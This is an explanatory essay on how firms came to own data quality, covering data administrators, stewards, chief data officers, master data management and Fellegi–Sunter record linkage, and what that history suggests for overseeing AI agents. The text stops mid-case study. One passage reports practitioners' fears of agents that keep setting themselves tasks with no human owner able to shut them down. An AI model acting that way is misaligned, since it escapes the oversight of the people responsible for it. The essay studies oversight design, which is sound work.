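# How firms came to own data quality, and what that suggests about the speed of AI oversight

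## What does it mean to own data quality, or to oversee an AI agent?

Data quality is how well data suit the use someone makes of them. The owner of data quality is the manager who decides what a record should contain and whom the firm turns to when the record is wrong. Firms kept computer records for decades before they gave that job to anyone in particular, then spent roughly thirty years creating posts for it, such as data stewards and chief data officers. Many firms are now giving work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in other systems with limited human direction. These firms face a similar decision about who answers for what the agents do.

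### One address, three departments

Suppose a furniture firm's customer moves house and gives the sales clerk her new address when she orders a table. Sales updates its own system, but billing still has the address from when she opened her account, and delivery has a copy from an older order with the flat number missing. The table and the invoice both go to her old building. She never sees the invoice, so billing adds a late-payment charge that it later has to cancel. The firm pays for a second delivery and for the hours its staff spend on the phone.

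Nobody here is careless, but sales assumes that billing looks after customer accounts, and billing assumes that addresses come from sales. Delivery prints whatever address its system holds and considers the system IT's responsibility. IT keeps all three databases running but has no way to know where the customer lives.

The faults in those records have standard names. The UK's Government Data Quality Hub, in *Meet the data quality dimensions* (2021), recommends judging data on accuracy, completeness, uniqueness, consistency, timeliness and validity. Billing's address was accurate once but is now out of date, delivery's copy is incomplete, and the three copies are inconsistent with one another. Billing's copy is still valid, because the postcode exists and the format is right, so it would pass an automatic check. The Hub warns that a valid value can still be false.

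How much a fault matters depends on how the data is used. A missing flat number can ruin a delivery but makes no difference to an analyst counting customers by city. *The Government Data Quality Framework* therefore treats quality as fitness for purpose, with the required level varying by purpose. A person, not the database, has to decide which uses count and how good the data must be.

### Who does what with the data

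That somebody is the data owner. The UK government's *Data ownership model* (2026) describes the owner as a senior person who approves changes to a set of data, knows who uses it and answers for its quality, but needs no detailed knowledge of the records. The data steward has that knowledge and looks after the data day to day. In the furniture firm, the owner might be the head of customer accounts. The steward would investigate the returned table, correct the record and maintain the agreed definition of "delivery address". The model also includes a data custodian, a technical expert who might make the flat number a compulsory field. Titles vary in practice. *Data Stewardship Decoded* (Verhulst, 2025) uses "data steward" for someone who arranges data sharing with outside organisations for public benefit.

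Owning data, in this sense, means having the right to make decisions about it, and has little to do with property. *Data ownership revisited* (Fadler and Legner, 2021) reviewed how several disciplines use the word "ownership" and found this meaning in information systems research. *Why Not One Big Database?* (Van Alstyne, Brynjolfsson and Madnick, 1995) gives the most precise definition. It defines the owner of a record as whoever can set other people's privileges to read, enter or alter it, and later withdraw them. Having those privileges does not make someone an owner. The paper borrows a term from the economics of contracts and calls the owner's power the residual right of control, which is the power to decide whatever the existing rules left open. Someone needs this power because no set of rules can cover every case.

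Van Alstyne and colleagues argue that ownership matters because it affects incentives. People drive rental cars less carefully than their own, and the researchers expect databases to decay similarly when their users do not own them. They cite a chemical company that moved all its financial transactions into one database under the corporate accountants. The divisional accountants still had to enter the figures but no longer controlled them, and problems with the database followed.

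Early studies therefore concluded that ownership should stay where the data originate. Fadler and Legner consider that advice intuitive but hard to follow once data flow across departments, as an address does. They add that ownership can itself cause conflict over sharing. For example, if sales owns the address outright, billing may wait a long time for a correction.

To settle such conflicts, firms use data governance, meaning the rules, roles and committees by which they decide who may do what with their data. A committee with members from sales, billing and delivery might agree that the address on the latest confirmed order counts as the true one. Customer records, like product and supplier records, are master data, which many systems share and depend on. Master data management is the process and software that reconcile the various copies of a record into one agreed version.

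Many firms now have a chief data officer, the executive in charge of the firm's data, at the top of this arrangement. A few companies began to create the post in the early 2000s. Lee, Madnick and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Cubic Framework for the Chief Data Officer* that firms usually do not hold committee members to account for the results because they have other jobs, but can hold a chief data officer to account.

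### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose the same firm now has an AI agent handle refunds. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. The refund agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, compares it with the returns policy, decides whether the firm owes money and pays.

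IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to act. An agent that only drafts recommendations needs very different supervision from one that makes payments unprompted, even if both run on the same model.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, gives the example in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) of an agent that handles refunds but does not always take account of the firm's extended returns policy. If the furniture firm allows sixty days over Christmas and its agent keeps refusing refunds after thirty, the agent will refuse every customer who asks between those two limits until somebody notices.

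Suppose a customer service manager asks for an AI agent, a vendor builds it, IT connects it to the payment system and a director signs the contract. It is then unclear who approved the agent, who should watch it and who may stop it. IT can switch it off but does not know the returns policy. Customer service knows the policy but may have no way to switch the agent off. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent that answers customer queries requires IT, customer service and the unit that controls data access to work together. This is the same problem as with the address, except that an old address does nothing until someone uses it, while the agent keeps making decisions.

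Who pays is the clearest part. The CMA explains that under UK consumer law a firm is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied the agent. The firm could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The law holds the firm responsible, but the firm notices a wrong refusal only if someone in it does. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues more generally that an organisation deploying an agent has to turn its liability into working arrangements before the agent acts, because liability alone will not stop a bad action in progress.

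One such arrangement is an agent owner, the named person who answers for what a particular agent does and can change or stop it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. A clerk who sets the agent to work on Monday's requests has delegated a task, but the owner is responsible for catching the error if the agent misreads the policy.

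Sources disagree on whether the owner must be a person. IMDA would let a firm tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or even another agent that supervises it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) rules out a committee, a function or a job title, and calls for an individual with defined authority whom others can ask afterwards why the decision was taken. It adds that the purpose of naming someone is to keep decisions from becoming untraceable within a group, and that one person should not carry the failure of a whole institution. The furniture firm's experience favours naming an individual, since each of its departments could blame another.

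AI oversight, the wider term, means a deploying firm's arrangements for knowing, judging and correcting what its AI systems do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly defines oversight as keeping an agent's activity visible so that the humans responsible for operations can interpret it and intervene. The EU's AI Act requires the people overseeing high-risk systems to have the competence, training and authority to do so. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), that rule assumes a degree of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice.

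Oversight can easily become a formality. IMDA counts payments among the irreversible actions that may call for human approval, so the firm might have an employee approve each refund. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a reviewer approved three hundred of a loan-servicing agent's proposals a day, and so let it wrongly freeze accounts. Even with no breaks in an eight-hour day, the reviewer had only about a minute and a half for each proposal. The book argues that the company is still responsible for the frozen accounts, and that such a reviewer is what the researcher Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person positioned to take the blame for a harm without the authority or information to prevent it. No court has yet divided responsibility between a company and its reviewer in such a case, so the argument is legally untested.

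### Post, practice and result

When a firm announces that it has put someone in charge, it may have achieved any of several things.

| Level | Customer address | Refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A post exists | The firm names a data owner for customer records | The firm names an agent owner |
| The practice is done | A steward compares the three copies every month and traces mismatches to their source | Someone who knows the returns policy reads a sample of decisions every week, overturns the wrong ones and has tried the off switch |
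| The result improves | Fewer tables go to the wrong building | Fewer customers get a wrong answer, and a mistake lasts hours instead of weeks |

Organisational researchers use the term "decoupling" for stopping at the top row, where a firm adopts a structure for show while daily work goes on as before. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) reviews this literature and describes a further gap, between a practice that people carry out in earnest and its intended goal. One of its examples is a research consortium whose partners committed substantial resources and still missed the project's goal.

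The furniture firm could fall into that gap without meaning to. A steward with a target for completeness might fill in every missing flat number from an old mailing list, which would raise the completeness score while the tables still went astray. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, consider this second gap the more common and more consequential one today. They argue that when it is hard to see whether the means serve the ends, organisations grow more complicated inside, constantly reform themselves and often divert resources from their core goals.

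This is why a date for one row of the table is weak evidence about the others. Lee and colleagues describe a US healthcare institution where a data quality manager tried to re-examine how the business collected and used customer data. Executives resisted, the institution abandoned the project and broke up the group, and some of its members left the company. A count of data quality posts would still have included this manager's. The work can also come before the title, as when a billing clerk rings customers to check addresses for years before anyone calls her a steward. And results can improve regardless of who is in charge, for example if address-lookup software on the order form cuts errors within a month.

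The evidence is also better for appointments than for practices or results. An appointment leaves a dated announcement, but to confirm a practice someone has to examine the work, and to show a better result the firm needs a count of errors from before the post existed. Histories of these roles are therefore likely to be most precise about appointments, which matter least.

The institutional learning curve is how a firm gets from having a rule or post to doing the work reliably, and how long that takes. In the table's terms, it starts on the day the post exists and ends when the practice holds up under ordinary conditions, such as the steward's holiday or a busy December. The result shows whether the firm learned the right practice. For agents, IMDA suggests watching how often human reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since a very low overrule rate may mean they are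 rubber-stamping. A very good agent would also produce a low rate, though, so the firm needs a separate measure of errors to tell the two apart. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for evidence that somebody has used or tested the power to stop the system, and regard an untested power as merely a claim.

### Why the speed matters

Van Alstyne and colleagues asked in 1995 who should own data. When the UK government published its data ownership model in April 2026, it noted that some public bodies were still at the early stages of creating one. The CMA had published its guidance on AI agents five weeks earlier. Firms are therefore taking on the oversight of agents while at least parts of the public sector are still working out who owns their data.

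Companies already use AI agents. IMDA's case studies include an agent that runs a monthly payroll and a company with 26 agents operating around the clock across almost all its functions. Practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) feared agents that keep setting themselves tasks with no clear human owner to shut them down. In the German public bodies that Schmitz and colleagues studied through six interviews, oversight of digital projects mostly meant approval at set moments, and staff did not generally think it continued once a system was running. Approval at set moments suits a new database better than the refund agent, which was approved and then went wrong at Christmas.

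If firms take as long to learn to oversee AI agents as they took to learn to manage address data, they will spend many years with a post that has little to support it. Whether it has to take that long depends on what caused the delay the first time. Firms may have spent some of those years waiting for job descriptions, software and executives' attention, which a firm in a hurry can now buy or copy. They may also have spent time learning what can only be learned by handling cases, and money speeds that up much less.

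## How did responsibility for data move from the IT department to named owners?

In the autumn of 1974 Thomas Bergin became leader of the Data Administration Project at the Veterans Administration, the US agency for former soldiers. He had never heard the term "data administration" before. The team's first task was to list the agency's data elements, meaning single items such as a surname or a date of birth. One office had estimated about 8,000 and another 12,000 to 14,000. The team started with the computer systems, passed 56,000 after three months and stopped counting. The agency kept veterans' names and addresses in 38 places. Depending on the system, "SSN" meant a Social Security number, a military service number or a hospital's station number.

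Different teams had built these systems for different users, and nobody had the job of comparing them. Bergin told the story at a symposium in May 1988 (proceedings in *Data Administration*, edited by Newton and Spielman, 1988) and thought every organisation that had rushed to use computers was in a similar state.

### The data administrator

The data administrators of the 1970s and 1980s tried to keep one record of what data an organisation held and what each item meant, so that new systems could reuse the data. They usually worked in the computer department, as a British researcher found in a survey of 212 organisations with database projects, carried out for the thesis *The impact of database systems on organisations*. Gillenson (1982), in *The State of Practice of Data Administration—1981*, called the practice young but firmly established. That finding came from IBM engineers who looked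 after the company's database customers in the United States, so it is weak evidence about firms that had no database.

At first it made sense for the computer department to be responsible for data. *Data Administration Workshop Proceedings* (Spielman, 1986) collects the talks from a government workshop opened by James Burrows, who directed computing research at the US National Bureau of Standards. Burrows recalled that in the early 1960s large electronic files were a technical matter that one central group managed. By 1985 people all over an organisation were collecting data that others could use. The main speaker, Robert Holland, complained that data administrators had drifted into solving each day's problems with whatever technology was current. He cited an estimate that organisations spent at least 15% of their revenue on handling information, and pointed out that most would put someone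 at the top in charge of any other resource that cost so much. Holland's company sold planning methods for data, so it stood to gain if data administrators took on a bigger role, but his point about cost is fair.

The speakers at the 1988 symposium had faced a different obstacle, resistance from other managers. Rick Barron of the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas said that middle managers resisted giving up control of their data to a common source. Joan Shapiro described units of Chemical Bank that considered their data their own. Margaret Skovira, the data administrator at the US Treasury's Bureau of the Public Debt, explained the resistance by asking the audience to imagine an organisation with no personnel office, where each manager hires and pays staff as the work requires. A personnel office with common pay scales would benefit the organisation, but each manager would lose control over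 something essential to their work. Data administrators were asking managers to give up control of their data in the same way.

Skovira also said that management announces the first appointment to such a post with fanfare, then waits to see what the newcomer will do. She advised doing something useful quickly. Some of the bureau's staff had been retyping figures from computer printouts into their PCs, so her team gave them a simple way to get at the data directly. But she warned that requests like this could crowd out the long-term work.

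By Bergin's account, most large organisations in 1988 still did not know how much data they collected or why they needed it, and the quality was poor. Fourteen years after the count at the Veterans Administration, many organisations had data administrators, but few had put data administration into practice. Administrators working inside the computer department could find 38 copies of an address, but they could not make the people who kept those copies agree on one.

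### Quality control from the factory

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked to manufacturing for a better method. In *Managing Data Quality*, Hansen and Wang (1991) compared an information system to a factory that turns raw data into finished data, such as a report or an invoice. Manufacturers had learned that inspecting finished goods finds defects without preventing them, and that it is cheaper to correct the process that causes them. This approach became known as total data quality management when applied to data.

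Hansen and Wang interviewed people at more than thirty-five organisations and studied four closely, under invented names. At a New York investment bank, a system meant to warn executives of risk missed a very large holding because the data were late or unavailable. The bank lost more than $250 million when interest rates moved. At a manufacturer, the chief executive set each of four divisions a target of a 10% operating margin. All four met the target, but the company as a whole did not, because headquarters and the divisions defined "operating margin" differently. A programmer could not have found this problem by checking the databases, because every figure was correct by its own definition.

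They also surveyed 24 organisations, mostly through senior computing staff, and asked for the biggest challenges in maintaining data quality. Assigning responsibility for it was among the four most common answers. The survey was small and the respondents were judging their own departments, but more than half still put the accuracy of their reports and records at 95% or less.

Hansen and Wang wanted one person, a data administrator with explicit authority, to be responsible for data quality and report to the chief information officer, the executive in charge of computing. They wrote that many organisations were tempted to call data quality "everybody's responsibility", which in practice led to confusion and inaction. They criticised the manufacturer for trying to push responsibility back to the departments where the data began, arguing that most quality problems come from badly designed and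 badly run systems and so are management's to solve. One of the banks in the study planned a central data administrator, and also had a policy that staff should enter data only once, as close as possible to its source, with automatic checks at that point.

Thomas Redman came to the same idea through telephone bills. He worked at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and wanted to use control charts to improve the telephone network but could not find a sponsor. Then an executive called to ask whether the charts might help with billing problems. They did, and the project led to AT&T's Data Quality Lab, as Redman recalled in *Management, not technology is the solution*, an interview with the consultancy EWSolutions.

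A control chart plots a measurement over time between two limits that mark its normal variation. Suppose a firm plots the share of its bills that contain an error. As long as the points stay between the limits, the process is behaving as usual, and only a change to the process will bring the share down. If one week's point jumps above the upper limit, something has changed, perhaps a new order form, and staff can look for the cause while the change is recent. In both cases the chart leads staff to examine how errors arise, whereas a clean-up only deals with errors already made.

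Redman also argued that firms should correct errors where they arise rather than clean up after them. At the furniture firm described earlier, a clerk could compare the billing and sales addresses every month and correct the differences, but the work would never end because customers keep moving house. If the sales system passed each new address to billing, most of the differences would not arise. But somebody has to get sales, billing and IT to agree to the change, which is harder to arrange than a monthly clean-up. The Data Warehousing Institute (TDWI) made a similar distinction in a report on data quality, saying that software can standardise addresses and match records, but entering data properly is purely a matter of business process.

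Redman argued for taking responsibility for data away from IT. He told EWSolutions that people had known for twenty years that data and IT were different kinds of assets and needed separate management, yet many companies still had their data staff report to IT.

### What users meant by quality

Hansen and Wang drew four measures of quality from their field research: accuracy, interpretability, availability and timeliness. In *Beyond accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) set out to replace such lists, which mostly came from researchers' experience or intuition, by asking the people who used data. They borrowed their method from market research, where firms ask customers which features of a product matter to them.

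They first asked 25 people working in industry and 112 business students with work experience to write down whatever came to mind when they thought of data quality, apart from a few obvious features such as accuracy. This produced 179 attributes. They then mailed 1,500 graduates of one university's business school a questionnaire asking them to rate 118 attributes from 1 (extremely important) to 9 (not important). They received 355 usable replies, a response rate of 24%.

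Wang and Strong analysed the ratings using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose scores tend to rise and fall together, on the assumption that such items reflect one underlying concern. For example, "readable", "clear" and "easily understood" fell into one group, which they named ease of understanding. The analysis gave twenty groups, or dimensions, which was too many to be practical, so they printed each dimension on a card and asked 18 people to sort the cards into piles. They then adjusted the categories and dropped five dimensions that people had placed inconsistently and had not rated highly. Another 12 people sorted the remaining cards into the four categories and put 81% of them where the researchers expected.

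The result was fifteen dimensions in four categories:

| Category | Dimensions | What the furniture firm might ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic | Accuracy, objectivity, believability, reputation | Does the customer live there, and do the drivers trust the record? |
| Contextual | Added value, relevancy, timeliness, completeness, appropriate amount | Does billing have the new address before it sends the invoice? |
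| Representational | Interpretability, ease of understanding, consistent format, concise format | Can the driver tell which number is the flat? |
| Accessibility | Accessibility, access security | Can delivery open the record, and can outsiders be kept out? |

Accuracy still came first, with "accurate" and "correct" getting the best average ratings of all 118 attributes. The study's contribution was to include attributes beyond accuracy, such as completeness. Wang and Strong had expected people to treat completeness as part of accuracy, but only four of the 18 sorters did so, while twelve grouped it with relevance to the task. Whether a record is complete depends on what someone wants to do with it.

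Everyone who answered the study's main questionnaire had attended the same business school, and 355 replies is a small sample for 118 attributes. Wang and Strong reran the analysis in different ways and found 14 of the 20 dimensions stable, but some that rested on a single attribute were not. They had sketched the four categories in advance and the last group of sorters had to use them, so the sorting supports those categories but does not rule out others.

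Still, the study changed who had to be consulted. Wang and Strong judged data by their fitness for use, as the UK government's framework does, and only the billing manager can say whether a week-old address is good enough. Computing managers at one investment firm thought their data were perfect because the data were accurate. When they went through the dimensions with the people using the data, they learned that some figures reached users too late and others did not show their currency or whether they were in thousands or millions. Users also would not trust figures without knowing where they came from.

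This meant that the business set the standard for data quality, but no one in the business was yet responsible for meeting it. Wang and Strong wrote mainly for computing managers, who were to find out what users needed and supply it. *A product perspective on total data quality management* (1998) went further, describing a method for carrying out a data quality policy set by the firm's top management. In 1991 Hansen and Wang had looked to the top management of the computing department to set such a policy.

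### Stewards, councils and a handbook

Data stewards spread because of a change in software. During the 1990s many large companies replaced separate systems with enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which run orders, stock, purchasing and accounts on shared records. A wrong supplier record that once affected one department could now disrupt several. According to Dataversity's *A Brief History of Data Stewardship*, large organisations began to appoint stewards from the business side during these projects to work with IT staff to correct data and agree standards. By the early 2000s many organisations had stewards, especially in finance, insurance and healthcare. Councils and committees set the rules that stewards applied, and later projects to reconcile copies of master data added to the stewards' work.

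Unlike the data administrators, the stewards knew the work. A steward in purchasing would know that two suppliers with similar names were separate companies, or that one supplier had changed its name, while IT staff could see only whether the records looked alike.

Under the new arrangement, the business was supposed to own the data and IT the applications. INFORMS's *Chief Data Officer* (2011), an article in a magazine for analysts, called this a widely accepted notion of the previous decade and argued that it had failed because in most organisations the business did not want to own the data and was not equipped to manage them. The article compared data with money. A chief financial officer sets the rules for spending and accounting for a company's money, even though the finance department does not own all of it, but nobody had similar power over data.

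Dataversity gives some reasons why stewards struggled. Firms often gave the title to whoever knew most about a set of data, without training them in what a steward does. Business units saw the work as an extra burden, it was unclear who was an owner and who was a steward, and the value of the work was hard to show. A firm could therefore appoint stewards without their work necessarily getting done.

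Progress was slow. *The Diffusion of Data Governance*, written around 2010 by the data quality blogger Harris, discussed a survey by the software firm Initiate. The survey traced data governance to the late 1980s but found it still immature in most organisations, with surprisingly little interest from executives. Harris thought it had not yet reached 16% of organisations, the point where the early majority begins in a standard model of how innovations spread. This was a practitioner's impression, not a count, but it suggests that only a minority of organisations had adopted data governance after about twenty years.

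The vocabulary took about as long to settle. At the 1988 symposium, which the Data Administration Management Association (DAMA) co-sponsored, Bergin joked that data administration was like pornography, hard to define but supposedly easy to recognise. DAMA first published its handbook, the *Data Management Body of Knowledge*, in 2009. It defined stewardship as making sure that data and their descriptions follow the organisation's policies and rules, so that the data are good enough to use. A firm appointing its first steward in 2010 could copy a definition that a firm in 1995 had to work out for itself.

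The handbook did not end the confusion, and in 2025 Verhulst still found four meanings of "data stewardship" in use: a set of skills, a role inside an organisation, an intermediary between organisations, and a set of principles. He proposed a new professional association to standardise the term.

### Twelve organisations over ten years

Richard Wang, who in 1991 had wanted a data administrator inside the computing department, later worked on the longest study of what came next. Lee and colleagues followed 12 organisations from 2003 to 2013, visiting them and interviewing 65 people (12 chief data officers, 25 other executives and 28 managers). They also surveyed 95 chief data officers and other data practitioners.

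Wang and his co-authors describe a common order of events. Organisations first gave data problems to a small group in the IT department, which cleaned up the data. When it became clear that many of the problems came from how the business worked, organisations appointed data quality managers and stewards and set up committees and councils. Problems continued, and a growing number of organisations appointed an executive. By 2014, Wang and his co-authors were arguing for an executive with authority across the whole organisation.

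The study was about chief data officers, so it was unlikely to include firms that were content with their stewards. Lee and colleagues accept that some firms can do without a chief data officer. A chief financial officer may be able to take on part of the job, and senior executives in one organisation worked together so well that it may not have needed a separate post. Lee and colleagues add that such cooperation is often short-lived.

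The healthcare institution mentioned earlier, which dropped its data quality project after executives resisted, shows why stewards and managers were not always enough. The data quality manager there was looking at how the errors arose, as Redman's approach would recommend. But the business processes involved belonged to executives who outranked the manager. Lee and colleagues conclude that managers at that level cannot dictate changes in business processes to more senior executives, let alone to outside partners.

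Their other long case is a US hospital whose data chief held five roles in ten years. She began by supplying state regulators with data on which the hospital's reimbursements depended. The hospital kept the same information in several places, the copies were inconsistent, and some departments did not want to release figures they did not trust. She had to check and clean all the data before every report.

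The hospital realized that it could not keep sending out good data unless its internal data was also good. The chief executive gave her a mandate to improve the internal data, and she took on a second role coordinating the work across departments. She set up regular data quality assessments and dashboards that showed problems so that staff could fix them. Staff began to trust the data, and the reports to the state became easier to prepare.

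Her third role was to make the improvement last. She created standards committees and working groups, and gave everyone in the hospital a data role, such as collector, custodian or consumer, in addition to their ordinary job. Each person's contribution to data quality counted towards their annual bonus. Unlike the "everybody's responsibility" that Hansen and Wang had warned against, this arrangement gave everyone a defined part and made one executive answerable for the whole.

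In her fourth role she worked with other hospitals, because insurers wanted measurements they could compare. She joined a consortium, helped set shared standards and trained other hospitals' data staff. When the gains from the hospital's own records levelled off, she moved to a fifth role, analysing patients' written comments to find improvements that doctors and nurses could make.

The order of the first three roles probably mattered. A bonus tied to data quality needs a measure that staff accept, and at the start the hospital had no figures that its departments trusted. She had also learned from preparing the reports which sources disagreed. The mandate then let her change how other departments worked, which the blocked manager could not do.

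Another organisation in the study, a company that sells data, named the people responsible on a smaller scale. Its chief data officer mapped every step in making a new product, with the time each step took and the person responsible for it. The officer reported that the map halved the time needed to bring new products to market.

The evidence for both successes is largely what the people involved told the researchers. Lee and colleagues do not count errors at the hospital before and after the changes, or separate the effect of the bonuses from that of the dashboards or the chief executive's support. They also do not date her moves between roles. Her last two roles dealt more with other hospitals and new uses of data than with correcting the hospital's own records, so she took less than the full ten years to get from clean-ups to named responsibilities.

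## How does master data management work, and why is it slow to set up?

Master data management is meant to replace repeated clean-ups, like the US hospital's before each report to the state, with one agreed record and a routine for keeping it right. At the furniture firm, the work on customer records would go roughly like this:

1. Managers choose the kind of record to reconcile, in this case customers.
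2. IT lists every system that holds customer records.
3. Software puts the fields into a common format, so that "Flat 3, 12 Mill St" and "12 Mill Street, Flat 3" look alike.
4. Software compares the records and picks out those that probably describe the same customer.
5. Managers decide which system's value to keep for each field when the copies differ.
6. A steward settles the cases that the software left open.
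7. The agreed record, which practitioners call the golden record, goes back to sales, billing and delivery.

Choosing the kind of record is quick if the firm doesn't try to do everything at once. O'Reilly's *Modern Master Data Management*, a chapter from a book on data in large organisations, advises firms to reconcile only stable, important data and to leave fast-changing data to the departments that produce them. The furniture firm would therefore reconcile addresses but not online shopping baskets.

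Listing the systems can be a bigger job than expected. *Establishing a MDM function* (Vilminko-Heikkinen, 2015) follows a Finnish municipality of 220,000 people whose units had mostly bought their own software until 2007. The municipality had about 400 systems, and staff also kept a large amount of master data by hand in Excel sheets.

### Scoring a pair of records

Matching records by exact comparison misses duplicates, because clerks misspell names and customers move house. It also produces false matches, since two records for Maria Garcia may belong to different people. A careful clerk looks at several fields together and gives more weight to a shared rare surname than to a shared common one. According to LIMSWiki's *Record linkage*, Howard Newcombe laid the foundations in 1959 for calculating with such weights. Ten years later Fellegi and Sunter, of Canada's national statistics bureau,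 gave the method its mathematical form in *Theory for Record Linkage*.

The method needs two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because clerks make mistakes and people change their names. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. A field that agrees adds log2(m/u) to the pair's score. A field that differs adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is negative when m is larger than u. A field that is blank in either record adds nothing.

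Suppose billing and delivery each have a record with the same surname and postcode but different birth dates.

| Field | Result | m | u | Calculation | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surname | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | log2(0.95/0.01) | +6.57 |
| Postcode | Agrees | 0.90 | 0.001 | log2(0.90/0.001) | +9.81 |
| Birth date | Differs | 0.97 | 0.003 | log2(0.03/0.997) | −5.05 |
| Total | | | | | 11.33 |

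The firm has set thresholds of 8 and 14. Software merges pairs that score above 14 and leaves pairs that score below 8 separate. This pair scores in between, so it goes to a steward.

Each point doubles the strength of the evidence, so a score of 11.33 means that this combination is about 2,570 times as common among pairs of records from the same person as among pairs from different people. But far more of the possible pairs come from different people. If two lists each contain the same 1,000 customers, only 1,000 of the million possible pairs are true matches, and a pair with this score has about a 72% chance of being one person. With 10,000 customers on each list, the chance falls to about 20%. Thresholds that work for a small firm can therefore produce too many false matches at a large one.

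Fellegi and Sunter let the user set two error rates instead of estimating that chance directly. One was for merging records of different people, and the other was for failing to match records of the same person. They proved that ranking pairs by this ratio leaves the fewest undecided at those error rates. People had to settle undecided pairs by hand, which was expensive, so Fellegi and Sunter doubted the usefulness of a method that left many.

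To simplify the calculation, Fellegi and Sunter assumed that coincidences are independent, so that two different people who share a surname are no more likely to share an address. Families break this assumption, since relatives often share both. A mother and daughter living together would produce exactly the pattern in the table, and so would one customer whose birth date a clerk had mistyped. The score of 11.33 is therefore too high.

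A blank field can do more harm than a wrong one. If delivery had no birth date, the pair would score 16.38 and the software would merge the two records without human review. The mother might then receive her daughter's invoices.

The records of the customer who moved house also go to a steward. Her surname and birth date agree but her postcode differs, which gives a score of 11.59 with the same values of m and u. This happens only if the software compares her two records. Two files of 100,000 records each contain ten billion possible pairs, so programs usually compare records only within blocks, such as those sharing a postcode, and her old and new addresses would fall into different blocks. The firm would need a second pass with different blocks, perhaps by birth date, to compare them.

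### One person's year

If the comparison leaves 20,000 doubtful pairs and a steward spends five minutes on each, the review will take about 1,670 hours, roughly one person's working year.

Five minutes a pair may be too few. Resnick (2017) notes that unless reviewers bring new data to a pair, it is unclear that their judgment is any better than the score. A steward who only rereads the two surnames, postcodes and birth dates has the same evidence as the software. To do better, she has to look through past orders or ring the customer. At fifteen minutes a pair, the job would take three years.

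The firm can shrink the pile by moving the thresholds closer together, but it will make more mistakes. Resnick notes that people have to choose the thresholds, and that the right choice may depend on how they will use the linked records. In a catalogue mailing, a missed duplicate costs the firm only an extra catalogue. In billing, a wrong merger can charge one customer for another's debts. The IT department cannot sensibly set the thresholds alone, because the people who know how much each mistake matters work in sales and billing.

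### Which copy wins?

After the steward confirms that two records describe one customer, the firm must still choose between conflicting values, such as two birth dates. Precedence rules determine which value to keep for each field. The furniture firm might take the delivery address from the latest confirmed order, the credit limit from billing, and the phone number from sales, whose clerks ring customers. No department is the best informed about everything, so the firm can't simply trust one system for the whole record. Always keeping the newest value also fails when a clerk opens an old record and saves it unchanged, because the system then puts today's date on an out-of-date address.

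Every precedence rule puts one department's entry above another's, so somebody needs the authority to set it. *Case Study Ciba* (Weber and Ofner, 2008) describes how Ciba, a Swiss chemicals company with nearly 14,000 employees, tried to assign that authority. Each senior manager in charge of a main business process, such as procurement or finance, owned a set of fields in the customer, supplier and material records.

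These managers had half a day a month for the role and struggled with it until full-time deputies took on the work. The chief information officer sponsored the project but had no authority over the owners or their deputies, who could refuse to cooperate. Disputes they could not settle went to the company's board. Nobody wanted to be the owner of processes that belonged to a single site, and Ciba had not solved that problem by the end of 2008.

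### Four designs

Firms also have to decide where the agreed record lives and who may change it. Datamation's *4 Popular Master Data Management Implementation Styles* lists registry, consolidation, coexistence and centralised designs. Microsoft's *Choosing MDM Hub styles* explains the two extremes. A registry hub holds only links to the systems that store the data. With a central hub, which Microsoft calls a repository, IT moves the data into the hub and rewrites the other systems to read from it. NATO's reference architecture describes the designs in between.

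| Design | Where the agreed record is | What sales, billing and delivery give up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registry | Nowhere as a stored record; the hub holds links to the three copies | Very little, since each keeps and edits its own copy |
| Consolidation | In the hub, for reports and reference | Their own version of the customer in company reports |
| Coexistence | In the hub and in each system, with changes possible in either | The freedom to keep a value that the others have changed |
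| Central hub | In the hub, where all changes take place | Direct control of the record, and the systems they are used to |

The designs that require the least change from departments also correct the least. With a registry, the furniture firm could see that it has three addresses for one customer, but the van would still go to the old one. The City of Helsinki's *Master data management*, part of its data strategy, is much stricter. Units that need master data use it directly from the source without copying it, and everyone is supposed to agree on what the data mean.

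Ciba first tried a loose design. In 1996 it built a central database of materials that fed its 60 local systems, one at each manufacturing site. Local staff could still change their copies of the records, so the copies stopped matching, and a central group sent out monthly lists of differences for others to correct. The database was also hard to search, so staff found it easier to create a new record than to look for the existing one, which produced more duplicates.

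Ciba's next system was a central hub. Previously, the typical employee who needed a new record could create it. Now they had to file a request, others had to approve it, and a specialist entered the result into the system. In 2008, setting up a new material took about ten days, against a target of five. Tighter control made the records more orderly but also made people wait longer for them, which helps explain why Ciba's data team still had to persuade the business that the process was worth following.

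### Three programmes

BT, the British telecoms company, began its data quality programme with a 1997 study that had a budget of £20,000, according to *Organizing Data Governance* (Otto, 2011), a journal article based on interviews and company documents. The study rated data quality as the top priority, so BT set up a team of two and made it responsible for customer names and addresses in its retail business. The team bought software to clean the addresses, and savings on postage covered a year's licence fee in three months.

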